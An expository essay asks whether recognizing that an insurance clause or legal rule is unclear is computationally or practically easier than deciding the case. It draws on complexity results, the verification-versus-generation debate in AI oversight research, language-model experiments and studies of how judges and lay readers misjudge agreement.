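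Knowing one reading doesn't generally make it easier to find another. Yato and Seta (2003), in *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution and Its Application to Puzzles*, studied this as the "another solution problem", in which one is given a problem and a solution and must find a different solution. Sudoku composers face it when they check that a puzzle has only one answer. For many problems, the known solutions don't help in the worst case. *ASP-Completeness Proofs of Puzzles Using the T-Metacell Framework* (2025) describes a class of problems for which finding another solution remains NP-complete however many solutions one already has.

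Something like the hidden rival reading occurs in tax law. The ordinary treatment of a transaction may be obvious to any accountant, while a specialist finds a defensible alternative by combining provisions nobody had thought to read together. The accountant gives the answer the authorities would give but does not know that the case is open to dispute.

### A policy with two known rivals

Now suppose the adjuster has both readings from the start, as with "from" in the wave claim. Both pass the test and give opposite outcomes, so she recognizes a hard case with almost no work.

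Suppose a court decides it by adopting whichever reading fits more of its past rulings. The direct reading fits all but one of them and wins if there is a tie. The number that the remote reading fits depends on how one settles n other terms, and the court uses the highest number possible. Let the same four conditions represent four rulings. Every setting of a, b and c breaks exactly one condition, so the remote reading fits three rulings. The direct reading also fits three, so it wins the tie and Tom does not get paid. If the court had made only the first three rulings, the remote reading would fit all three and the direct reading two, so Tom would get paid.

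In general, the court pays exactly when some setting meets every condition, so the satisfiability question now arises in deciding the case rather than in recognizing that it is unclear. Many long-running legal disputes are similar. Every lawyer in the field can name the two positions, but which is better depends on how each fits a large body of other law.

So neither recognition nor resolution is computationally easier in general. Both can be easy, as when a rule has few choices, or difficult, as when a rule combines a hidden rival reading with a complicated ranking. Two readings are enough to prove that a rule is unclear, but anyone who argues from this that recognition is easier still has to show that, for the rules people actually use, the second reading is easier to find than the ranking.

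### Readings that must survive their rivals

In the model so far, whether a reading is admissible does not depend on the other readings. The definition of interpretive indeterminacy is stricter, because it requires that nothing settles which reading is right. The model becomes stricter too if a reading counts as admissible only when no rival defeats it.

Two opposed readings then no longer prove that a case is hard, because a third might defeat one of them. The proof must now show that there are two opposed readings and that no other reading defeats either. Even if a program can quickly tell whether one reading defeats another, it may have to consider every candidate. Questions of this form, "is there something such that, for all others, ...", belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which most complexity theorists believe is larger than both NP and coNP. Recognizing a hard case now involves ruling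 out other readings, just as recognizing a clear one does.

In the policy with two known rivals, suppose that one reading defeats another if it fits more rulings, and that the rule about ties no longer applies. With four rulings, the direct and remote readings each fit three at most, so neither defeats the other and the case is hard. With three rulings, the remote reading defeats the direct one and the case is clear. The adjuster can't tell whether the case is hard or clear until she finds the best fit for the remote reading, and by then she has done the work of deciding it.

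For the policy with a hidden rival, the effect depends on why courts adopt the everyday reading. If they consider it the better interpretation, it rules out every rival, and no claim under the policy is hard. If they adopt it only to break ties, as they do with *contra proferentem*, the rivals remain and are as hard to find as before. Much of the disagreement about whether recognition is easier therefore depends on how much comparison with rival readings the word "reasonable" is taken to require.

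### Sentences with two parses

Finding a second reading of a sentence sometimes takes little computation, even when there are billions of candidates. Lee, in *Fast Context-Free Grammar Parsing Requires Fast Boolean Matrix Multiplication*, gives the example "List all flights on Tuesday", which can be a request for a list of Tuesday's flights or a request to wait until Tuesday and then list every flight. A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building phrases out of words and smaller phrases, and a parse is one way of building a sentence by those rules. A sentence with two or more parses is ambiguous, and so is any grammar that permits such a sentence.

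The number of parses can grow exponentially with the length of a sentence. In a tiny grammar that Lee describes, a phrase is either the letter "a" or two phrases side by side. A string of 20 a's then has 1,767,263,190 parses. A parser can avoid listing them all by recording, for each stretch of the string, every way of splitting it into two smaller phrases. There are only 210 stretches and 1,330 splits, which the parses share. The string is ambiguous if some stretch in a complete parse can be built in two ways. The work is polynomial, growing with the cube of the string's length.

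Vo, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of General Context-Free Parsers*, measured how much the ability to handle several parses slows a parser. They compared six general methods with standard parsers, which are faster but accept only restricted grammars without ambiguity. On those grammars, where no input has a second parse, the fastest family of general methods took about three times as long as a standard parser in the median case, a slowdown many applications could tolerate.

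A parser can reuse its analysis of "flights on Tuesday" in any larger phrase that contains it, because the grammar treats the phrase the same way everywhere. The toy model does not allow this saving in general. In the policy with a hidden rival, a condition can link any two terms, so settling one part of the policy may leave the rest as uncertain as before. The difficulty of finding a rival reading depends much more on these links than on the number of readings.

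A rule that can be parsed two ways doesn't make every case hard. Suppose an insurer's written procedure is "if the claim is for wind, then if it exceeds $10,000, send an inspector, else pay at once". The "else" can belong to either "if". Both parses require an inspector for a wind claim of $50,000. For a wind claim of $2,000, the insurer pays at once if the "else" belongs to the second "if", but has no instruction if it belongs to the first. For a hail claim, the insurer pays at once if the "else" belongs to the first "if", but has no instruction if it belongs to the second. Programmers call this the dangling else, and Vo and colleagues note that most programming languages attach the "else" to the nearest available "if". A parser that follows this convention decides every such case immediately, without having to detect the ambiguity.

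Determining whether a grammar is ambiguous is much harder than determining whether one sentence is. Brabrand, Giegerich and Møller, in *Analyzing Ambiguity of Context-Free Grammars*, cite proofs going back to 1962 that the question is undecidable for grammars, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every grammar, however much time it has. A program can parse a grammar's sentences in order of length. If the grammar is ambiguous, the program will eventually reach a sentence with two parses. If the grammar is unambiguous and permits infinitely many sentences, the search never ends. As in the toy model, finding two parses proves ambiguity, but failing to find them, however long the search, doesn't rule it out.

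A system that refers unclear cases only has to examine the case it has received. Someone drafting a policy who wants to guarantee that no future claim will be unclear faces a harder question, because she must rule out unclear claims that nobody has made yet.

### Arguments that attack one another

*Coherence in Finite Argument Systems* (Dunne and Bench-Capon, 2002) analyzes a model of disputes introduced by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. The model consists only of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. A set of arguments is self-defending (Dung's word is "admissible") if its members don't attack one another and do attack every argument that attacks any of them. A preferred extension is a self-defending set that is not part of any larger one. It represents a complete position that somebody could hold.

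In Tom's case, argument A is that "from" includes remote causes, so the insurer should pay. Argument B is that "from" means directly from, so the insurer should refuse. A and B attack each other, which gives two preferred extensions, one containing only A and the other only B. Suppose we add argument C, that the hail clause uses "directly from", so "from" alone must mean something broader. C attacks B, and nothing attacks C. The only preferred extension now contains A and C, and the claim is clear. But someone may point out, as argument D, that the insurer copied the hail clause from another company's form, so its wording is not evidence of what the wind clause means. D attacks C and so defends B. The preferred extensions are now A with D and B with D, and the claim is hard again.

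An argument is credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one preferred extension, and sceptically accepted if it belongs to all of them. Dunne and Bench-Capon report that testing for credulous acceptance is NP-complete. Every self-defending set can be extended to a preferred extension, so one self-defending set that contains the argument is a short proof that the argument is credulously accepted. Two such sets, one containing A and one containing B, prove that both answers to Tom's claim are tenable.

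Showing that the insurer must pay, however, requires showing that A belongs to every preferred extension. This question is complete for Π₂ᵖ, the class of complements of problems in Σ₂ᵖ, so it is presumably harder than any problem in NP or coNP. It is harder because even a counterexample is difficult to check. If an opponent produces a set without A and claims it is a preferred extension, one can quickly confirm that the set defends itself, but confirming that no larger set does so is coNP-complete. The second check is needed because a larger set that defends itself might contain A.

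The result depends on what counts as a complete position. Another definition uses stable extensions, which are sets of arguments that don't attack one another but do attack every argument outside the set. Checking whether a set meets this definition is quick, so an opponent's counterexample can be checked quickly too, and deciding whether an argument belongs to every stable extension is only coNP-complete. Finding one position that contains an argument is NP-complete on both definitions, so the earlier definition adds work only for someone trying to show that every position contains it.

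### Learners that may abstain

A system that refers cases also learns from the answers it gets back. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied learners that may answer "I don't know" but must not give a wrong answer. The learner has to identify an unknown function from a known list of candidates. Inputs can arrive in any order, including the least helpful one. Whenever the learner abstains, it receives the correct answer, and the goal is to abstain as few times as possible.

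The simplest method keeps every candidate that fits the answers so far. If all the remaining candidates agree on the next input, the learner gives their answer. If they disagree, it abstains, and the correct answer, once revealed, eliminates at least one of them. With N candidates, it abstains at most N − 1 times. This is the toy model's test for a hard case, with a court added to rule on each referral. A system that started with 1,024 candidate readings would refer at most 1,023 claims before only one reading was left. The comparison is limited because these learners assume that one candidate was correct all along. In Dworkin's terms, they abstain because of uncertainty about a question that always has an answer.

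This demand for certainty can force a learner to abstain many times to avoid one mistake. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, consider functions of n yes-or-no features that are true for exactly one combination of features. With three features, there are eight combinations. A learner that is allowed mistakes can answer "false" every time until the special combination turns up. It makes one mistake there and then knows the function. A learner that must never be wrong can't answer "false" for a combination it hasn't seen, because that might be the special one. If the special combination comes last, the learner abstains on the other seven before working out the eighth by elimination. In general it may have to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times, which is 1,048,575 times with 20 features.

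Li and colleagues had already given a similar example, using functions that are true only when certain features all have particular values. An ordinary learner of these functions makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a learner that never errs may have to abstain on the order of 2^(n/2) times.

The order can't reverse here as it did between the two policies. Any learner that never errs becomes an ordinary learner if it guesses wherever it would have abstained, and it then makes at most as many mistakes as it would have made abstentions. By this count, knowing exactly where one's knowledge ends is at least as hard as learning to answer, and it sometimes takes exponentially more abstentions than ordinary learning takes mistakes. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, attributes the difference to the self-awareness the task requires, whereas an ordinary learner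 "blithely predicts" without considering its own confidence.

This is the best formal support for the view that recognition needs more than resolution, but it depends on the word "never". Sayedi and colleagues show that if the learner may make one mistake, the abstentions for functions with a single special combination fall from 2ⁿ − 1 to zero. For any list of N candidates and k permitted mistakes, they give a method that abstains at most

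(k + 1) × N^(1/(k + 1))

times. With 1,024 candidates, the guarantee falls from 1,023 abstentions with no mistakes to 64 with one mistake and about 30 with two. The method takes a vote among the remaining candidates and abstains only if the minority is large. A system that refers cases on this principle would ignore a reading that almost no surviving candidate supports, accept an occasional miss and spare its reviewers most of the false alarms.

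For some kinds of functions, a learner needs little computation to tell exactly which answers it can work out. Suppose each of three goods has a fixed but unknown price. A shopper who has paid $3 for one of each, and $1 for the first good alone, can work out that the second and third together cost $2. She can also tell that she doesn't yet know the price of the third good alone. Li and colleagues explain that a simple linear algebra check separates the totals a learner can work out from those it can't. With d goods and no errors in the data, the learner has to abstain at most d times.

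### Worst cases and ordinary rules

These results show that neither recognition nor resolution is always easier. The fact that two readings prove a case hard does not always make recognition easier than resolution, because recognition is not easier for the policy with a hidden rival. Having to know every reading does not always make recognition harder either, because it is not harder for the policy with two known rivals.

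These results reveal much less about how often an ordinary rule causes such trouble. If P and NP differ, no fast method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem, but most instances may still be easy, and small ones nearly always are. An insurance clause with ten open choices has 1,024 readings, which a computer can test in a fraction of a second if somebody has written the test. Even undecidable problems can be manageable in practice. Brabrand and colleagues built a tool that either guarantees that a grammar is unambiguous or reports that the result is inconclusive. On real grammars from the study of RNA, it verified that the unambiguous ones were unambiguous and located the sources of ambiguity in the others. The tool's running time can in theory grow exponentially with the size of the grammar, but this wasn't a problem in their experiments.

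Rival readings may also differ from the everyday one in only a few choices. The direct and remote readings of Tom's policy differ in just one. If every realistic rival differs from the everyday reading in at most two of n choices, an exhaustive search has to test only n + n(n − 1)/2 candidates. That is 55 for ten choices, and for 60 choices it is 1,830 out of more than a billion billion possible readings. Someone could count how many choices separate the two sides in disputed cases. The number is probably small in everyday insurance disputes but may be larger in tax law, where advisers are paid to find unusual combinations.

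Complexity results also measure the number of steps an exact method needs, so they don't determine how well a person or a language model performs without one. An experienced judge can rank two readings well without computing how each fits every past ruling, and a language model can overlook a missing fact that a simple program would detect.

Most importantly, the toy model starts with a list of choices and a test for which readings are admissible. In real disputes, people argue about the test because they disagree over what is reasonable. They also often lack the list, because it has never occurred to them that a word like "from" involves a choice.

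## The analogy with checking an answer being easier than finding one

Complexity results don't show how people and language models handle ordinary rules, so many people argue from experience instead. Someone can spend an evening solving a sudoku and then check the answer in a minute. If spotting a hard case is like checking the answer, and deciding the case is like solving the puzzle, a system could be good at spotting hard cases long before it is good at deciding them.

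### The principle in AI research

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk about supervising AI systems whose work people can't reliably judge, the alignment researcher Jan Leike relies on the principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it. For example, a person searching a large program for bugs will miss many, but if a second AI system points to a line and names an input on which it fails, the person only has to check that claim. Leike describes a test of this idea on summaries written by an AI system, by people, and by people who deliberately included a subtle flaw. Readers found more flaws in all three groups when they could see a language model's critiques, though Leike called the effect fairly subtle so far.

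In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He notes that some tasks are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier, as when a teacher writes an answer key before a math competition.

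Wei's first condition for easy training is that everyone agrees what a good solution is. Deciding the wave claim fails this condition because reasonable readers disagree about whether the insurer should pay. Recognizing that the claim is hard might meet it, since people who disagree about the waves can still agree that a panel of twenty careful readers split eleven to nine. An insurer could collect such votes in advance and train a system to predict how readers split. Recognizing hard claims could then be easier to train than deciding them, even if it isn't easier to do. But the panels would be slow and expensive, and the system would learn to overlook any reading that the panels had overlooked.

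### Problems that people choose because they are easy to check

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the intuition comes from a biased sample. People who think about P and NP mostly think about problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. They can conclude only that when checking is easy, it is easier than solving.

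His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do, but no method of checking whether a program halts gives the right answer for every program.

One commenter replied that the intuition comes from everyday life, not complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and people often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. According to the commenter, Wentworth's example shows only that making something with a certain property can be easier than judging a borderline case. Someone who needs to make a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall can make one 12 inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes precise instruments and some philosophical work on what "tall" means, but whoever ordered the sand can avoid this by asking for a taller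 pile.

Another commenter in the same thread replied that checking is hard when the checker has to be right about every possible input, especially if someone is trying to fool it. Reviewing papers seems easy, this commenter argued, because reviewers don't have to catch every error. The first commenter answered that someone who delegates work only needs a meaningful chance of catching problems. It may be very hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, the commenter added, but it is usually easy to confirm a correct report of one. A third commenter objected that confirming reported problems one at a time never shows that no problems remain.

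The sand pile is close to a hard case in the sense used here, and the advice to ask for a taller one works for some people who deal with rules. A lawyer who finds "from" unclear in a draft policy can change it to "directly or indirectly from". But an adjuster has to take claims like Tom's as they arrive, including those near the border, so she is more like someone who must judge arbitrary programs than someone who writes a simple one.

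In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that the researcher Paul Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy, which is a stronger view than the slogan. Others disputed this description of Christiano, but the distinction between "easier" and "easy" matters for referral, because recognizing hard cases could be easier than deciding them and still be too difficult for a system to do well. A commenter on that post doubts that checking is easy even in ordinary shopping. Someone choosing a refrigerator may want the one that best serves her long-term values, and it is hard to specify a test for that. Leike, by contrast, uses shopping to support the principle, since choosing the smartphone you prefer is easier than building one. Both can be right, because finding a phone you like is easier than establishing that no other phone would have been better.

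### What a checker receives

Another example from the thread shows that the difficulty of checking depends on what the checker is given. It is easy to make a number that is the product of two primes by multiplying two primes together. But if the product has hundreds of digits, someone who receives only that number has no known fast way to confirm that it is the product of two primes. If the maker also hands over the primes, the check is easy. A different commenter said more generally that "verify", in complexity theory, means checking a proof that comes with the answer, whereas Wentworth's checker receives a program with no proof that it halts.

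The two readings of "from" are like the two primes. If Tom's lawyer and the insurer's lawyer have each written a letter defending one reading, an adjuster with both letters can start by checking whether each reading is reasonable. An adjuster with only the policy and the claim has to search for the second reading herself, and the sudoku analogy gives no reason to expect that search to be easy.

She still has to search for readings, even though a claim has only two possible outcomes and she knows both in advance. She could ask whether a reasonable person might pay the claim and whether a reasonable person might refuse it, and call it hard if both answers are yes. But to justify a yes she must find a reading that supports that outcome, and to justify a no she must satisfy herself that none exists.

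The analogy can also support the opposite conclusion. Recognizing that a rule is unclear can require thinking of a less obvious reading, which is like finding an answer. Once someone has written down both readings, deciding the claim means comparing them, which is a kind of checking. Deciding is therefore easier for an adjuster who rarely thinks of second readings but has good judgment about the ones she sees.

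So a designer can make recognition more like checking by having someone else supply the readings. Lawsuits work this way, since each side pays a lawyer to find the reading that helps it. An insurer could have one model write the best case for paying, another write the best case for refusing, and a third judge whether both cases are reasonable. In the discussion at Leike's talk, an audience member described a similar method, getting two physicists to argue with each other, for dealing with claims about quantum gravity that he didn't really understand.

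With Leike's bug checker, a person can run the program on the suspicious input and see whether it fails. The third model would still have no such test for whether a reading of "from" is reasonable. A model that must argue for payment will also always produce an argument. For the toolbox, it might argue that the policy covers any damage that happens while the wind is blowing. If the judge accepts this, the insurer gets a false alarm instead of a possible miss.

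A checker that worked on half-finished readings would make the search much shorter. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which the task is to get a string of zeros from a source that produces zeros and ones at random. For 20 zeros, a checker that looks only at finished strings needs about 21 million random digits on average, while one that rejects each wrong digit at once needs 40. Similarly, an adjuster who could tell early that a line of interpretation was hopeless would find reasonable rivals much faster. In the worst case, though, such a checker is no easier to obtain than the rival itself. In the policy with a hidden rival, telling whether a partly settled reading can still be completed is another satisfiability problem.

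### When more than one answer is acceptable

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compare producing an answer with verifying one by asking whether someone who was perfect at one task could use that ability to do the other. By this test, verifying is easier when a question has exactly one correct answer. A perfect producer can verify a candidate by producing the answer and comparing the two, but a perfect verifier might have to try an enormous number of candidates before finding one that passes.

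The comparison changes as the number of correct answers grows. Suppose S is the set of possible answers and A is the set of correct ones. Someone who guesses at random and checks each guess needs

|S| / |A|

attempts on average. If one answer in a thousand is correct, that is 1,000 attempts, and if half are correct, it is two. Verifying needn't get any easier. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts: a bigger board is easier to hit, but drawing its exact edge can still be difficult. They add that the edge is sometimes simple. There are infinitely many odd numbers, and a glance at the last digit is enough to recognize one.

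An insurance claim has one acceptable answer if it is clear and two if it is hard, so a coin toss between the two answers to a hard claim always gives an acceptable one. Recognizing a hard claim means finding out whether one answer or both are acceptable, which requires finding the boundary of the set of acceptable answers. That boundary is sharp where the policy depends on a measured wind speed of 55 mph, but much less sharp where coverage depends on the word "from".

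When several answers are acceptable, an adjuster also can't check an answer by working out her own and comparing the two. If only one answer is right and she knows it is "refuse", she can reject "pay". If both may be defensible, knowing that "refuse" is defensible doesn't help her judge "pay". But if deciding means predicting what a particular court would hold, only one answer is correct, and the existence of a second defensible answer makes deciding no easier.

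Chandak and colleagues also compared generating and verifying answers in language models, using the Qwen family on advanced math problems and on exam questions with up to ten options. For generation, a model saw only the question and wrote its own answer. For verification, it judged each option separately as true or false, and it succeeded only if it accepted the correct option and rejected all the others. The two success rates were close, and the smaller models were worse at verifying. Choosing among options shown side by side was much easier than either task.

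The strict scoring helps explain why verification had so little advantage. A model that judges each option correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets all ten right only about 60 percent of the time. With two options, as in a claim that the insurer either pays or refuses, it would get both right about 90 percent of the time. The result still counts against the slogan, because a model that must judge every candidate has more chances to go wrong than one that answers directly.

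Checking became far more reliable when the model had an answer key. On the math problems, Chandak and colleagues measured how well automatic graders agreed with the true grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the correct answer and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the correct answer. An insurer could use this by keeping a list of wordings that have already caused disputes. A small model could probably match the wave claim to an entry such as "Does 'from' include remote causes?" much more reliably than it could discover the problem without the list, but it would miss new disputes.

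### Measured gaps on facts

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three gaps that researchers often treat as one. The computational gap is between checking a puzzle's solution and finding it. The factual gap is like the difference between recognizing a name on a list and remembering it unaided. The aesthetic gap is between seeing that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant and being able to write it. Judging whether a reading of a rule is reasonable is most like the aesthetic case, because there is no agreed measure of success. Most of the precise measurements are of the factual gap.

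Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact, then asked the models both to name the cure and to say whether a given substance was the cure. All the models learned to answer the yes-or-no questions before they could name the cure. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly and leveled off higher.

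The same study tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 on the scores of professional basketball games from 2013. The model gave the right score 50 percent of the time when asked for one. When shown a score, it accepted correct ones 80 percent of the time and rejected incorrect ones 88 percent of the time, an average of 84 percent. Comparing 84 with 50 overstates the advantage of checking, because a coin toss would get 50 percent on the yes-or-no questions and a random guess at a score would almost never be right. To assess how useful verification is, Davidson and colleagues subtract what a trivial strategy would achieve, which leaves 34 points here.

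They then imagine that Alice and Bob propose different scores for a game and that Alice is right. They calculate from the model's error rates that it would accept only Alice's score 70 percent of the time, only Bob's about 2 percent, both about 10 percent, and neither about 18 percent. A system might treat accepting two incompatible answers as the sign of a hard case, even though each of these questions has a single correct answer. If a claims system made errors at the same rate, it would flag about 95 of 950 clear claims as hard. More reasoning would not necessarily help, since greater reasoning effort made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

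In one experiment, models were better at generating the correct answer than at checking answers. After the models had learned an invented fact, Davidson and colleagues changed the answer and trained them only on the new version. The models then gave the new answer instead of the old one, but when asked about each answer separately, they accepted both. The training had not included anything showing that the old answer was now false. An insurer that amends its policy could run into the same problem. A model might apply the new wording correctly but still accept the outcome under the old wording, which would make a clear claim look hard.

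West and colleagues raised the idea that models might be better at producing output than at judging it in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), using models that are now long out of date.

### Measured gaps without a checkable answer

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, measured a gap in fiction, where nobody has an answer key. A model wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared them in pairs and chose the one that won most often. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then judged the chosen story against stories that had gone through no selection. If G is the average quality of a single story and V(N) is the average quality of the story that the model picks from N of its own, the gap is

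V(N) − G.

The gap was positive even when the model chose between only two stories. It grew with the number of stories, and it was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion.

Motwani and colleagues then used the smaller model's own comparisons to train it, adding one criterion of quality at a time. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's work 70.5 percent of the time, so the gain was not just an artifact of GPT-5.2's judgments. When the model was trained on a fixed list of criteria instead, its score on the list kept rising but its stories stopped improving. A system rewarded for listing "reasonable" readings of a rule might likewise learn to write readings that look reasonable to its judge.

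These results show that judging can be easier than producing even where experts agree only moderately, as they do about fiction. But judging in this experiment meant choosing the better of two finished stories. In a dispute over a rule, the equivalent is choosing the better of two readings that someone has already written down, which is deciding what the rule requires rather than recognizing that it is unclear. Writing the stories corresponds to coming up with the readings. If the gap between judging and producing carries over to rules at all, a model may choose well between readings it would seldom have thought of.

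The comparisons also forced the model to pick one story, so they didn't test whether it could recognize that two stories were equally good. A tester could repeat each comparison many times and treat a nearly even split as a tie, but such a split might also mean that the model was guessing.

### How far the analogy supports each grade of recognition

The analogy gives some support to the lowest grade, sensing that something is unclear. In Davidson and colleagues' experiments, models could tell true statements from false ones before they could state the facts themselves, so partial knowledge can be enough for a useful yes or no. Similarly, an adjuster who has seen a few disputes about the word "from" may hesitate over the waves before she can say why. But this extrapolates from questions with one right answer, and how often GPT 5.4 would accept two incompatible scores suggests that such hesitation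 would produce many false alarms.

If recognizing that a rule is unclear means naming its rival readings, the analogy supports the view that recognition is easier only when someone else supplies those readings. Confirming that the more remote reading is reasonable is then probably easier than deciding whether it should prevail. Without that help, the reader has to find the readings, and if checking is easier than finding, this should be the harder part.

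The analogy gives no reason to think that the highest grade, establishing that no reading prevails, is easier than deciding what a rule requires. This is like certifying that a program has no bugs, which requires ruling out every flaw, including those nobody has pointed out. An overlooked hail clause in Tom's policy would be like such a bug.

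## Experiments on judges and lay readers of legal texts

Researchers have directly tested one part of recognizing that a rule is unclear, which is predicting whether other readers will disagree about it. They show people a clause and a claim, ask how the claim should be decided, and then ask how many other people would give the same answer. The researchers can check this estimate by counting the answers, even though nobody can mark the decision itself right or wrong. Readers who recognize hard cases should expect much more disagreement about them than about clear ones.

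People tend to overestimate how many others share their judgments, which psychologists call false consensus bias. In a 1977 experiment, students who preferred brown bread guessed that 52 percent of students shared their preference, while students who preferred white bread guessed that only 37.4 percent would choose brown. In *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008) describe that experiment and ask whether the same bias affects people who read contracts.

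### Contaminated sand and a dynamite blast

Solan and colleagues based two stories on terms that real courts had disagreed about. In one, employees of a company that sells sand for sandblasting inhale contaminated sand and develop a lung disease. One of them sues and wins, and the company claims on its insurance. The outcome depends on whether "pollution" caused the illness. In the other, a ski resort uses dynamite to level the ground for a new lodge, and the shock damages a house a quarter of a mile away. The outcome depends on whether "earth movement" caused the damage.

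The researchers recruited 120 people from the line at a concession stand in a park and gave each of them one story. For half, the policy excluded damage from pollution or earth movement, so a "yes" meant that the insurer would not pay. For the other half, the policy specially covered such damage, so a "yes" meant that it would. The two groups answered almost alike. In the sand story, 13 of 30 readers said yes when that meant the insurer would not pay, and 14 of 30 when it meant the insurer would. Sympathy for one side therefore doesn't seem to explain the answers, and the researchers combined the two groups.

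Each reader said whether pollution or earth movement had caused the damage, choosing "yes", "no" or "can't decide". Readers then estimated how many of 100 volunteers would agree with their answer and said how confident they felt. Answers to a last question, about fining the insurer, were too erratic to use. The researchers also piloted some obvious cases, including a uranium mill whose toxic sludge seeped into a town's drinking water, and 92 percent of the answers were as expected, which indicates that people were paying attention.

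The table gives the results for these readers and for a group of judges who read the same stories.

| Readers and story | Answer | Number | Actual share (%) | Average expected share (%) | Overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay readers, pollution | Yes | 27 | 45.0 | 60.5 | 15.5 |
| | No | 25 | 41.7 | 63.4 | 21.7 |
| | Can't decide | 8 | 13.3 | 38.4 | 25.1 |
| Lay readers, earth movement | Yes | 24 | 40.0 | 67.4 | 27.4 |
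| | No | 24 | 40.0 | 63.1 | 23.1 |
| | Can't decide | 12 | 20.0 | 36.5 | 16.5 |
| Judges, pollution | Yes | 4 | 12.1 | 69.5 | 57.4 |
| | No | 20 | 60.6 | 68.8 | 8.2 |
| | Can't decide | 9 | 27.3 | 77.2 | 49.9 |
| Judges, earth movement | Yes | 7 | 22.6 | 71.0 | 48.4 |
| | No | 22 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 1.5 |
| | Can't decide | 2 | 6.5 | 79.0 | 72.5 |

A reader's error is the share of people she expected to agree with her minus the share who actually did. For the lay readers of the sand story, the average error is

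(27 × 15.5 + 25 × 21.7 + 8 × 25.1) / 60 = 19.4 points.

For the blast story it is 23.5 points. Even without the true figures, one can tell that at least one group in the pollution story overestimated how many people agreed with it. Those who said yes expected 60.5 percent agreement and those who said no expected 63.4 percent, and both groups can't be in the majority.

However, a reader who overestimates agreement can still recognize that a rule is unclear. Someone who expects 63 people in 100 to agree with her also expects 37 to answer differently. If an insurer referred every claim on which at least 20 percent of readers chose the less popular answer, an adjuster who guessed 63 would refer this one. Only readers who expected more than 80 percent agreement would fail to refer it. Individual errors had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so some readers probably did expect that much agreement,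 but the averages don't show how many.

The readers' own doubts were a poor sign of how much they disagreed. Those who took a side split almost evenly, yet only 8 of 60 answered "can't decide" about the sand and 12 of 60 about the blast, or one in six overall. For the sand story, 54 of the 60 were at least moderately confident in their answers. A confident reader may still know that others disagree, but an adjuster who referred only the claims that made her hesitate would seldom have referred these.

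### Sixty-four judges

Solan and colleagues also gave the stories to 64 state and federal judges at a conference, using only the version in which the policy excludes the damage. The judges agreed with each other more than the lay readers did, and most said no to both questions. Nine of the 33 judges who read about the sand couldn't decide, and neither could 2 of the 31 who read about the blast. Together they make up 11 of the 64, again about one in six.

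On average, the judges overestimated agreement among judges by 25.9 points for the sand and 15.0 for the blast. These averages combine very different errors. For the blast, the 22 judges who said no expected 72.5 percent agreement and were almost exactly right. The 7 who said yes expected 71 percent and were wrong by 48 points. Because both groups made nearly the same guess, the larger group seems to have been accurate only because its members happened to be in the majority, and the judges in the minority had no greater sense that others disagreed.

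The nine judges who couldn't decide about the sand recognized that the case was unclear, but they wrongly expected 77 percent of judges to be undecided too. Solan and colleagues consider this mistake harmless if the judge's doubt leads her to rule that the wording is ambiguous. It would also be harmless in a referral system, because the claim would reach a reviewer.

The 20 judges who said no about the sand expected 69 percent of judges to agree with them, but only 50 percent of lay people. About 42 percent of lay people actually agreed. The four judges who said yes expected more agreement from lay people than from judges. Overall, the judges overestimated lay agreement by 16.9 percentage points for the sand and 21.8 for the blast.

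Whether these claims are hard depends partly on whose reading counts. Lay readers were evenly divided, but judges who took a side answered "no" by 20 to 4 on one claim and 22 to 7 on the other. Someone who thinks a policy means what trained lawyers take it to mean could call both claims fairly clear. But real courts had disagreed about similar claims. Solan and colleagues recommend that judges treat such disagreement as better evidence of ambiguity than any judge's confidence. An insurer follows the same advice if it refers claims on which two adjusters differ.

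### Forty-six policies in three versions

Two disputed terms are too few to show how well people distinguish unclear cases from clear ones. Waldon and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 1,380 online recruits (1,338 after exclusions) and 46 sets of stories built on 25 insurance terms. Each set had three versions of a story, like the one about Tom's roof, toolbox and waves. The researchers expected most people to find the claim covered in one version and not covered in another, and thought the third could be judged either way. Each recruit read one version of each kind, each about a different policy.

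On the stories meant to be unclear, recruits overestimated agreement by 15.3 points on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 14.1 to 16.5. The clear versions show that people expected only slightly more agreement where there was more. For every 10-point rise in actual agreement with an answer, the average estimate rose by about 2 points. If 50 percent of readers share an answer to one story and 90 percent share an answer to another, the estimates would differ by only about 8 points instead of 40. People who answered "yes" also expected about 10 points more agreement than people who answered "no", whether or not more people actually agreed with them.

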